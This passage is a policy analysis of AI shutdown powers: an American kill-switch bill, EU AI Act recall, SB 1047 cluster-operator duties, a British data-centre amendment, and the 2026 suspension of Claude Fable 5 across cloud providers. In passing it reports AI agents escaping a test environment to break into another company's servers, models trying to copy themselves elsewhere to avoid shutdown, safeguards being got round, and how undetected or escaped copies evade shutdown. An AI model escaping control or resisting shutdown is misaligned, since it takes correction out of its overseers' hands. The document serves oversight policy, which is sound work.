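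Under the narrow meaning, the invented developer with 10,000 running copies must be able to stop the 7,000 on its own servers, and the 2,500 at cloud partners matter only if a partner meets the three conditions itself. Under the wide meaning, the developer violates the rules as soon as they take effect, because it can't stop the 100 copies on a customer's isolated network or the 400 running from leaked weights. A court would probably choose the narrow meaning, since a company with leaked weights could never comply with the wide one. CISA would do better to write a rule in between that covers every copy a company runs or supplies under a contract. The company could then still sell to the isolated customer, but only if it had some way to stop those copies.

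### Whether the bill covers the incidents its sponsors cite

The sponsors wrote in the press release announcing the bill, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that it addressed the problems behind two recent incidents. In one, OpenAI's test agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill may not cover that break-in, because its definition of a covered incident includes only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt and adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill is about technology that companies offer to others.

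On the bill's text alone, OpenAI would have a stronger argument than the department. The department could argue that the agents' attack on another company's servers was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, and the agents were still working on the task they were given in the test. OpenAI could also deny that the agents were pursuing an unintended goal, because the evaluation had prompted them to find and exploit weaknesses.

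The draft is stamped July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so its drafters presumably did not write the exclusion with that case in mind. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because developers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and deception during tests and would do so less if every success counted as a federal emergency. Congress could keep that protection but limit it to events that stay inside the test environment. The change would matter beyond OpenAI, because Lieu's case for passing the bill in 2026 also relied on hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models, which also happened during cybersecurity testing.

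In the other incident, the Commerce Department used export controls in June against two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. This case does not fit the bill's terms any better. Researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, but the bill's list of covered incidents does not include weaknesses that people might exploit. The press release describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires an incident to have already happened.

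### Supporters, critics and the state of the bill

The bill's supporters are mostly organisations that campaign on AI risk, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance, argued that no existing law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. His example supports having a switch but also shows its limits, because the company could not shut down a copy running on a server it doesn't control.

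Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the broadest criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an attack, and he fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He also thinks it is dangerous for the government to have an off switch for any communications technology. The bill gives some basis for this last worry because the Secretary could identify individual accounts for suspension, although an order would still require a covered incident. Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the date on the draft makes that hard to believe.

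TJ Marlin, who runs an AI security company and supports the idea in principle, raises more practical problems in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done on other people's networks. Criminals can run open or foreign copies that American orders cannot reach. Nobody can shut down an agent that has not been detected. A shutdown mechanism at every large AI company would also attract people who want to steal it or fake an order. Detection seems the most serious problem, because the procedure starts with an incident that the department knows about, and a system that conceals its actions well would never cause an order. The risk of a fake order would be easier to reduce, but the bill does not say how a company should check that an order is genuine.

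Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a separate Senate bill, would require a kill switch but leave its use to the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent on September 16, and that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul raised a similar concern, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software for drug prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill would exclude most software of that kind, though perhaps not the large model it runs on.

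As of late November 2026, Lieu and Moran's bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before January 3, 2027, when a new Congress would convene and he would have to reintroduce it. Its chances may be better in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and elected Lieu to their House leadership, and that Moran became a co-chair of a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. The bill would also compete with two other proposals, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's plan would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and Representative Pramila Jayapal's would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

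### Recall, withdrawal and stop buttons in EU law

EU law treats AI much like other products, and authorities have long had powers to remove dangerous products from the market. Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) distinguishes withdrawal from recall. Withdrawal means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies to systems that the provider (the company that supplies them) has already made available to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI in their work. It covers any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use.

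If a company sold a diagnostic program to 50 hospitals and found a serious fault, withdrawal would prevent its sale to a 51st. Recall would mean getting the first 50 to return the program or stop using it, or disabling it remotely. Recall is therefore much closer to halting copies. But recall is defined by its aim, so a provider could carry one out in good faith and still leave some copies running. The shutdown test is stricter because it requires that every copy actually stop.

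Unlike the American bill, the EU AI Act gives the deployer of a high-risk system the ability to stop it. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, policing, critical infrastructure and medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider to supply such a system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the person overseeing it bring it to a halt in a safe state. Because each deployer can stop its own copy, nobody needs a central list of copies. Such a rule could work for a copy on an isolated network, which the developer can't reach but the customer's own staff can. It wouldn't help with an escaped copy, whose operator may not want to stop it.

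Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. National authorities can eventually have a high-risk system recalled over persistent paperwork failures, such as a missing declaration of conformity (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 83*). These duties are not yet in force. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

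General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules, which the Commission enforces itself. Its strongest power, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, is to request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Act also lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the highest penalty in the American bill.

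Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to a recall, which is far more drastic. A provider would surely argue that a recall can't require less evidence than a weaker measure, and the general principle of proportionality in EU law would support that argument.

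Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Providers also have procedural rights under an earlier EU regulation, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced by Springlex, 2024). That regulation generally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. Under the American bill, a company would have to comply with an order before contesting it.

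### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

Article 3 defines recall only for AI systems, but Article 93 applies the word to models. A system is something a person can use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component inside it. The Commission would presumably use the same definition for both. But companies that receive a model often build it into their own products, so a recall might have to pass through several companies before it reached users.

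The provider of a hosted model can comply with a recall by turning off access for customers in the EU and instructing its cloud partners to do the same. The Commission's power concerns the Union market, so the same copies could keep serving everyone else from the same chips, which would not satisfy the shutdown test.

The Commission's powers still apply to a model whose weights are published for free. The EU AI Act's definition of making a model available on the market, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. Openly licensed models are exempt from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission could therefore ask a company to recall an open-weight model, and the company would have to work out how to respond.

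The company could begin by deleting the files from its own site and asking other hosting platforms to do the same. This would be a withdrawal rather than a recall, because it only prevents further downloads. To recall the copies already downloaded, the company could write to every business that had registered for access, publish a warning, and offer a corrected replacement. If its licence allowed, it could also end the right to use the model and ask businesses to confirm in writing that they had deleted it. But many open licences are irrevocable, and the company can't write to people who downloaded the model anonymously or disable copies on other people's disks.

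A provider that took all these steps might well satisfy the definition of recall, because each step aims to take the model out of use, but thousands of copies could still be running. The Commission would then have to either accept the effort or fine the provider for failing to do something impossible. The definition leaves out people who run the model at home as a hobby, because they do not count as deployers. It fits an escaped copy even less well, because the provider never supplied that copy to anyone.

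### Whether the Commission has used the power

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission made its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. A request is an early step that can lead to an evaluation of the model, but it does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

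After OpenAI filed a report on an incident involving its agents, a journalist asked on September 11 whether the EU AI Act gave the Commission any way to deal with such cases. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall in public in connection with specific incidents, and considers a recall unlikely.

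In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and no Article 93 request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model seems to have become public since. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the EU had enough tools to deal with out-of-control AI systems. That may be true of a hosted model whose provider cooperates. Nobody has yet tested the recall power, and if the first case involved downloaded weights, the Commission would have to decide how many copies could still be running after a successful recall.

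## Shutdown by data-centre operators in California's bill and a British amendment

A company can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded or stolen, but every running copy needs hardware that somebody operates. A law can therefore make data-centre operators responsible for shutting copies down. An operator can cut the power to a machine without the developer's help and without knowing where the weights came from. California's SB 1047 included such a duty for operators of large computing clusters, alongside the developer's own shutdown duty. In 2026 British MPs and peers proposed going further by letting a minister order data centres to shut down.

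### What SB 1047 required of cluster operators

Section 22604 of the California Legislature's enrolled text applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, a group of linked machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures for establishing who the customer was, how it was paying, its business purpose and whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to check again each time the customer used that much computing power. It also had to record the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, keep its records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request.

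The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or operate models "under the customer's control". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in June 2024 the duty covered only resources being used to train a covered model, so an operator could have met it without being able to stop copies that were already serving users. The enrolled text added those copies. It also said "models" rather than "covered models", so the operator of a large customer's machines had to be able to stop every model the customer ran on them, including models developed by others. This would have included stolen weights that a thief was running on a big enough rented cluster, even though the developer's own duty ended with the theft.

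But the bill never said when the operator should use this switch. It required developers, but not operators, to describe the conditions for a full shutdown in a safety protocol. The operator would presumably have waited for a court order, a request from the developer or an obvious emergency.

The duty also concerned only customers. A cloud partner is not its own customer, and the people sending prompts to the model it hosts use far too little computing power to train one. If the contract gave the developer no control over the partner's copies, it was not clear that either the developer or the partner had to be able to stop them. The section did not apply to public bodies that run their own supercomputers, because the bill did not count them as persons.

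The fines for operators were small, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A developer's maximum for a first violation was at least $10 million, or 200 times as much. Some difference was reasonable, because the Attorney General could fine an operator simply for having no off switch, whereas a developer's penalty depended on actual harm or an imminent threat. An operator also has less influence over what a model does. Still, an operator renting out 100,000 chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would earn $200,000 an hour, so the maximum first fine would have equalled 15 minutes' rent. The threat of an injunction or a claim for damages would have mattered more.

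### How many chips it takes to run one copy

The bigger problem is that training a large model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. The figures below assume Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision.

| Threshold or task | H100 chips | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster | 100,000 | Theoretical maximum speed |
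| Training with 10^26 operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 40% of maximum speed |
| Training with 10^26 operations in a year | 8,000 | 40% of maximum speed |
| Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model | 16 | 8-bit weights, 80 gigabytes of memory per chip |

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the training run needs about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40% of maximum speed, that requires chips with a combined maximum of 2.9 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 29,000 H100s. The running copy's trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, take up 1,000 gigabytes, or 1,200 with the usual 20% extra. That fills 15 chips, so the operator would use two of the usual eight-chip machines.

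The first two rows of the table show that SB 1047's thresholds did not fit together. A developer could have trained a covered model in 100 days on a cluster of 29,000 chips, and the cluster's operator would have had no duties, because the cluster was less than a third of the size needed to count. (The bill did not specify a precision. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, which would lower the cluster threshold to roughly 50,000 chips, still well above 29,000.)

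The bill also did not say how long a customer could take to train a model. Sixteen chips are "sufficient to train a covered model" if they run for about 495 years. No court would have accepted that reading, but 8,000 chips could finish in a year, and an operator would have had to guess whether a customer with that many counted as having enough.

Under either reading, a rule about copies would have a very large gap. A customer that rents 16 chips to run one copy has about 1/1,800 of the 29,000 chips needed for the 100-day training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could hold 6,250 such copies, each rented by a different customer, without any customer triggering the operator's duties. The invented developer's 400 escaped copies would need 6,400 chips if its model were this size. Even if one thief rented all 6,400 from one company, that would be less than a quarter of the 29,000.

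Lowering the threshold to 16 chips would close the gap, but operators would then have to question university laboratories, animation studios and thousands of small companies about their intentions. A better rule would require operators to be able to switch off any customer's machines, but require detailed questions only for customers large enough to train a frontier model. Cloud companies already suspend the accounts of customers who don't pay, so the shutdown requirement would add little cost.

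### The British proposal for a ministerial order

The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattack and extends them to large data centres for the first time. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, tabled a new clause to the bill with the support of MPs from several parties. ControlAI, the campaign group that also backs the American kill switch bill, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the text.

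Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed the government to make regulations giving a minister the power to shut down either whole data centres or the AI systems that they use or deploy. Before giving an order, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk included large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

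The clause dealt with preparation in more detail than either SB 1047 or the American kill switch bill. It would have required regulations making data-centre operators install the equipment needed to carry out an order, provide a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These exercises could reveal faults such as an autoscaler that restarts the model in another building. Failure to meet the requirements would have been a criminal offence, although the clause did not set a penalty. Before reopening after a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

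The amendment also put limits on the minister, who would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If the government closed premises or turned off systems itself, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

However, the clause would probably not have covered an escaped copy. It counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it was available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to providers of essential services. A copy that a thief runs for himself on two rented machines is available to neither. Since the definition of an emergency used the same phrase, the minister could not have shut down the whole data centre either, even if that copy was attacking the electricity grid. The same would be true of a developer's unreleased model that escaped during testing. This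 looks like an oversight, because the clause also required regular reports to Parliament on AI systems that might "escape human oversight".

### The debate and the government's answer

MPs debated the clause on June 16, 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Sobel called it a "big red button" for catastrophes and compared it with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already gives ministers wide emergency powers. He expected the cost to be minimal, since only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. The clause's wording fits poorly with that estimate, because it covered data centres used for training, deploying or operating AI systems, with no minimum amount of AI work, which describes a great many commercial data centres.

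Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued that the country must be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently cannot. Operators can switch off their own machines, but she is right on the narrower point that the government has no rehearsed way to make them do it.

The minister replied that the bill already lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated organisation when a compromise of its network, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. He said such a direction could make the organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it. This power is in one respect wider than Sobel's, because a risk to national security is easier to show than a catastrophe. But a hospital that isolates a model protects only itself, and the copy it was using may keep serving everyone else from the same chips. The minister did not explain how operators would be ready to obey an order quickly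 if nothing required them to install equipment or practise. Sobel had already said he would not push the clause to a vote, so the Commons never decided on it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then tabled a revised version in the House of Lords. According to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it extended the duties to AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale, and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for operators and providers who fail to comply. It also changed the definition of an emergency to include any AI system operating from a data centre, so an escaped copy would have counted. But the minister could still have ordered a particular AI system shut down only if it was deployed on a substantial scale, so the main power against an escaped copy would have been to close the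 entire data centre.

Including AI providers also helps with models hosted abroad. An order to a British data centre cannot stop a model that runs in Ireland or Virginia and that British hospitals use over the internet. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem* argues that British companies also need to rely less on foreign technology. A provider with a British office and British customers would at least have something to lose by ignoring the minister.

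The peers' version was due for debate in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection blocks an amendment. The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), dated September 4, starts at clause 37. The revised clause was to go after clause 29, so peers had presumably dealt with it by then. Its supporters would have to bring it back at a later stage to get a vote.

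Even if the amendment passed, small sites might escape it. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told a Commons committee that the bill uses a data centre's capacity as a proxy for how essential it is, and would partly cover smaller centres if they supplied essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). The general threshold is one megawatt of computing equipment. A machine with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so one megawatt supports roughly 100 machines, or 50 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The threshold is far lower than California's, which works out at around 125 megawatts, but a thief with two machines in an office basement would still be below it.

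### What an operator knows about its customers' models

An operator knows who pays for each machine, how much power it draws and how much data it sends and receives, but usually not which model it is running. A customer that rents whole machines installs its own software and can encrypt its disks. The H100 also has a mode that protects data and programs while the chip is working on them. Cloud companies sell this mode because it stops their own staff from seeing them. In some data centres the operator supplies only space, electricity and cooling, and the machines belong to the tenants.

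Power and traffic readings can help distinguish training from serving. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends enormous amounts of data between them but little to the outside world. Copies that serve the public are busier when their users are awake. These patterns are much less useful for finding one particular copy. Sixteen chips running a stolen model look very much like sixteen running a legitimate model of the same size, and a customer who wanted to hide could add meaningless work to smooth out the readings.

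Whether this matters depends on whether the government's order names a customer or a model. If it names a customer, the operator only needs its billing records to know what to stop. If it names a model, the operator has to find it, and may have to choose between stopping too little and stopping far too much. Suppose an escaped copy is carrying out an attack from 16 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Turning off the building would also stop the other 99,984. If traffic records link the attack to a customer renting 160 chips, the operator can stop just those, interrupting only 144 chips doing other work. Good records of who is using which machine would therefore limit the damage more than an imperfect method of recognising models.

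That damage could be serious. In the debate, Sobel argued for the power by citing the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. Closing a data centre that hospitals depend on, however, could have much the same effect. SB 1047 required developers to consider critical infrastructure before a full shutdown but did not require this of cluster operators, who are more likely to have unrelated customers on the same site.

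### Chips that need permission to run

Researchers have proposed hardware that would reveal more about what chips are doing, or stop them from working without permission. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules. They suggest measures such as security features built into the chips and separate monitoring devices attached to them. They caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheating, and that the monitoring itself would need safeguards against abuse. Their study covers only development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips, so a 16-chip copy would be outside its scope.

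James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more direct form of control. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits that let it work only while it has a valid licence. To renew the licence, a circuit generates a random number, the licensing authority signs a new licence containing that number, and the circuit checks the signature. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, and the large number of circuits is meant to defeat physical tampering.

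An ordinary shutdown order has to reach the machine, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops by itself unless someone renews the licence. That could work even against a stolen model on a hidden or disconnected network. But the licence applies to the chip, which cannot distinguish a stolen model from a hospital's scheduling software, so the authority would still have to know which chips to refuse. Petrie's design is also for future chips, so a thief could use the ones that companies have already installed.

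In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed backdoors in its H20 chip, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a control built into the hardware would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and hackers could exploit. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest here, since foreign customers may not buy chips that an American authority can disable, but those customers' fears are reasonable. The worst danger of a licensing scheme is probably that a government, or an attacker who blocked the renewals, could stop every chip that depends on them, including those in hospitals and power companies. A stolen signing key is probably less dangerous, because it would let the thief keep chips running. Longer licences would reduce the danger of a mass shutdown, but they would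 also give an escaped copy more time to run, up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it if licences lasted 30 days.

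## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 across cloud partners

In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all its customers, three days after launching them. No government has yet stopped a model with licensed chips or a minister's order to data centres, so this is the closest thing to a real trial of such a shutdown. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted organisations, mostly for defensive cybersecurity. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller resellers, so the episode tested whether a developer could withdraw a model that other companies were also serving.

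### The order and the dispute over it

The dispute began when Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud partners and a major investor in the company, called officials on the night of June 11 to report that its researchers had got round some of the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so.

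The written order arrived at 5:21 pm. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

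The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was more capable than Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously and fixing or pausing the model. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and that every safeguard in the industry has some weaknesses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration Amazon had obtained.

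Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its case against this order looks strong, although most of the published test results are its own. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who also thought the government had overreacted.

### When customers lost the model and got it back

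Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to the copy of the notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own, recorded that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It last answered just before 9:58 pm and returned an error at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. A regulator who relied on the status page would have recorded the suspension 69 minutes before Willison lost access.

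Amazon posted its own notice at 9:26 pm, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves. It told customers of Bedrock, its service for hosting models, that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. Amazon does not seem to have published when Fable 5 stopped answering on Bedrock. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, added a note to its launch announcement the same day saying it had suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced a suspension for all users of the gateway, through which Vercel sells access to many developers' models.

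The evidence is much thinner for two of the three big cloud partners, Google and Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but not its suspension or return, and Microsoft does not seem to have published a time for the suspension on its Foundry platform. The best public evidence that both stopped serving the model is Anthropic's own promise on June 30 to "re-enable" it there.

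Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored its own services on July 1. At 2:50 am Eastern time that day, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod successfully called the model through Amazon Bedrock, as described in its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Two other ways of calling the model through Bedrock still failed.

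| Route | Who operates the service | When access ended (June 12, Eastern time) | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | 9:59 pm for one user | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Hour unknown, notice at 9:26 pm | By 2:50 am on July 1 |
| Google Cloud | Google | No dated notice | No dated notice |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, with Anthropic guaranteeing the service | No dated notice | No dated notice |
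| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, as a reseller | Hour unknown | July 1 |
| Vercel's AI Gateway | Vercel, as a reseller | Hour unknown | July 1 |

Accounts differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* gives 19, which is the number of days from June 12 to July 1. A customer who lost access late on June 12 and regained it during July 1 was without the model for between 18 and 19 days.

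The cut-off took 4 hours and 38 minutes, while Anthropic's repair of a routing fault in September 2025 took two weeks to reach every platform. It is hard to tell how much faster an emergency stop could be, because some of those hours may have been spent on legal advice and talks with officials. The earlier demand for a shutdown within 90 minutes doesn't show what is achievable, since Anthropic never agreed to it. Still, an agent in the middle of a cyberattack could do a lot of damage during a few hours of negotiation, and an off switch would not shorten that delay.

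### Who had to act

Control over these copies can be judged by asking what would have happened if the company between Anthropic and the customer had done nothing.

Anthropic could end access on its own apps and API without going through a cloud partner. The same was probably true of Claude Platform on AWS. Its customers log in and pay through Amazon and might reasonably have thought of it as an Amazon product, but AWS (2026) describes the service as "operated by Anthropic".

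Bedrock is different because Amazon operates it on its own infrastructure. If Amazon had ignored the request, Bedrock would presumably have kept serving customers, whatever Anthropic did to its own service. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Claude on Foundry runs in Microsoft's data centres, while Anthropic processes the data and guarantees the quality of service. Neither company has explained which of them can stop a copy there.

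Resellers such as Vercel pass requests on to whoever runs the model, so it matters much less if they fail to act. The web-hosting company Netlify told its customers at 4:25 am on June 13 that requests for Fable 5 were failing because Anthropic had suspended it, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Netlify did not need to switch anything off. But a reseller that bought access from Amazon's Bedrock would have stayed connected until Amazon acted, and its customers might not have known which supplier it used. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to check whether any of their providers were still sending requests to the suspended models.

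### Whether Anthropic controlled the copies on Bedrock

The copies on Bedrock are a good test of what "controlled" means in SB 1047, which does not define the word. Anthropic wanted the copies unavailable, and Amazon said it was acting at Anthropic's request, which looks like control. But the request could have been either an instruction that Amazon's contract obliged it to follow or a favour, and the companies have not published the relevant terms.

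Amazon also had its own reasons to comply. It had raised the alarm, and continuing to serve an export-controlled model to foreigners would probably have broken the law. The case therefore shows how a willing partner behaves under government pressure. A more informative case would be one where a developer tried to stop a model for its own reasons, such as a worrying test result, while a partner with paying customers thought the worry exaggerated.

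A developer that rents servers gives the stop command itself, and the servers' owner would have to interfere to prevent it from working, whereas on Bedrock the copies keep running until Amazon acts. This difference seems large enough to justify treating the two cases differently in law, even though all control depends on somebody's cooperation, whether a server owner's or that of the developer's own engineers.

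A rule on copying should therefore count a partner's copies as controlled only if the contract requires the partner to stop them within a fixed time, even if it disagrees with the reason, and to provide evidence that it did. Anthropic's contract with Amazon may already include such terms. The events of June 12 don't show whether it does, because Amazon would probably have complied even without such terms.

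### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic cut off Americans, though the government's order did not require it, because the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and the order took effect immediately.

The legal difficulty comes from the "deemed exports" rule. As Steptoe, another law firm, explains in its account of the case, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the restrictions applied to a French engineer working in Boston but not to an American on holiday in Paris.

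Stopping particular copies would not have helped either, because a single running copy can serve Americans and foreigners at the same time. Anthropic would have had to sort users by nationality before their requests reached the model. Even a list of its customers' nationalities would have left out many users, because a company may connect Fable 5 to an internal tool for all its staff or to an app that anyone can download. In both cases, Anthropic would see the company's account but not the individual user.

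*Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already collected its users' citizenship. It concedes that it would be harder to make the companies that host or resell the model enforce the same restriction. The government's partial solution was to approve organisations. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of them in the United States, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Approving organisations is manageable for a product with few customers, but it would be very slow for one that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

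An authority can therefore stop one group of users within hours only if the developer and its partners already know who belongs to that group, which means collecting sensitive information about everybody. Many people would object less to an occasional shutdown for all users than to a permanent register of who is foreign.

### Ended access and running copies

The suspension shows that Anthropic and its partners could cut off customers' access. It doesn't show that they stopped every copy, which the shutdown test requires. The order didn't require them to stop every copy, so Anthropic could have complied fully while thousands of copies ran for its American employees.

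The public evidence concerns only access to Fable 5. Willison received an error message saying that the model was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8 instead. He would have received the same message whether the weights had been removed from every chip or were still loaded. FableWatch, a website that tested Anthropic's API and one reseller every 60 seconds to detect the model's return, had the same limitation.

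Most of the copies probably stopped. Chips are expensive, demand for Anthropic's other models continued, and neither Anthropic nor Amazon had any reason to leave thousands of chips loaded with a model they couldn't sell. But some copies were almost certainly running before Fable 5 returned, because Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to the approved organisations while Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public. Someone who checked only the public service would have wrongly concluded that no copies were running.

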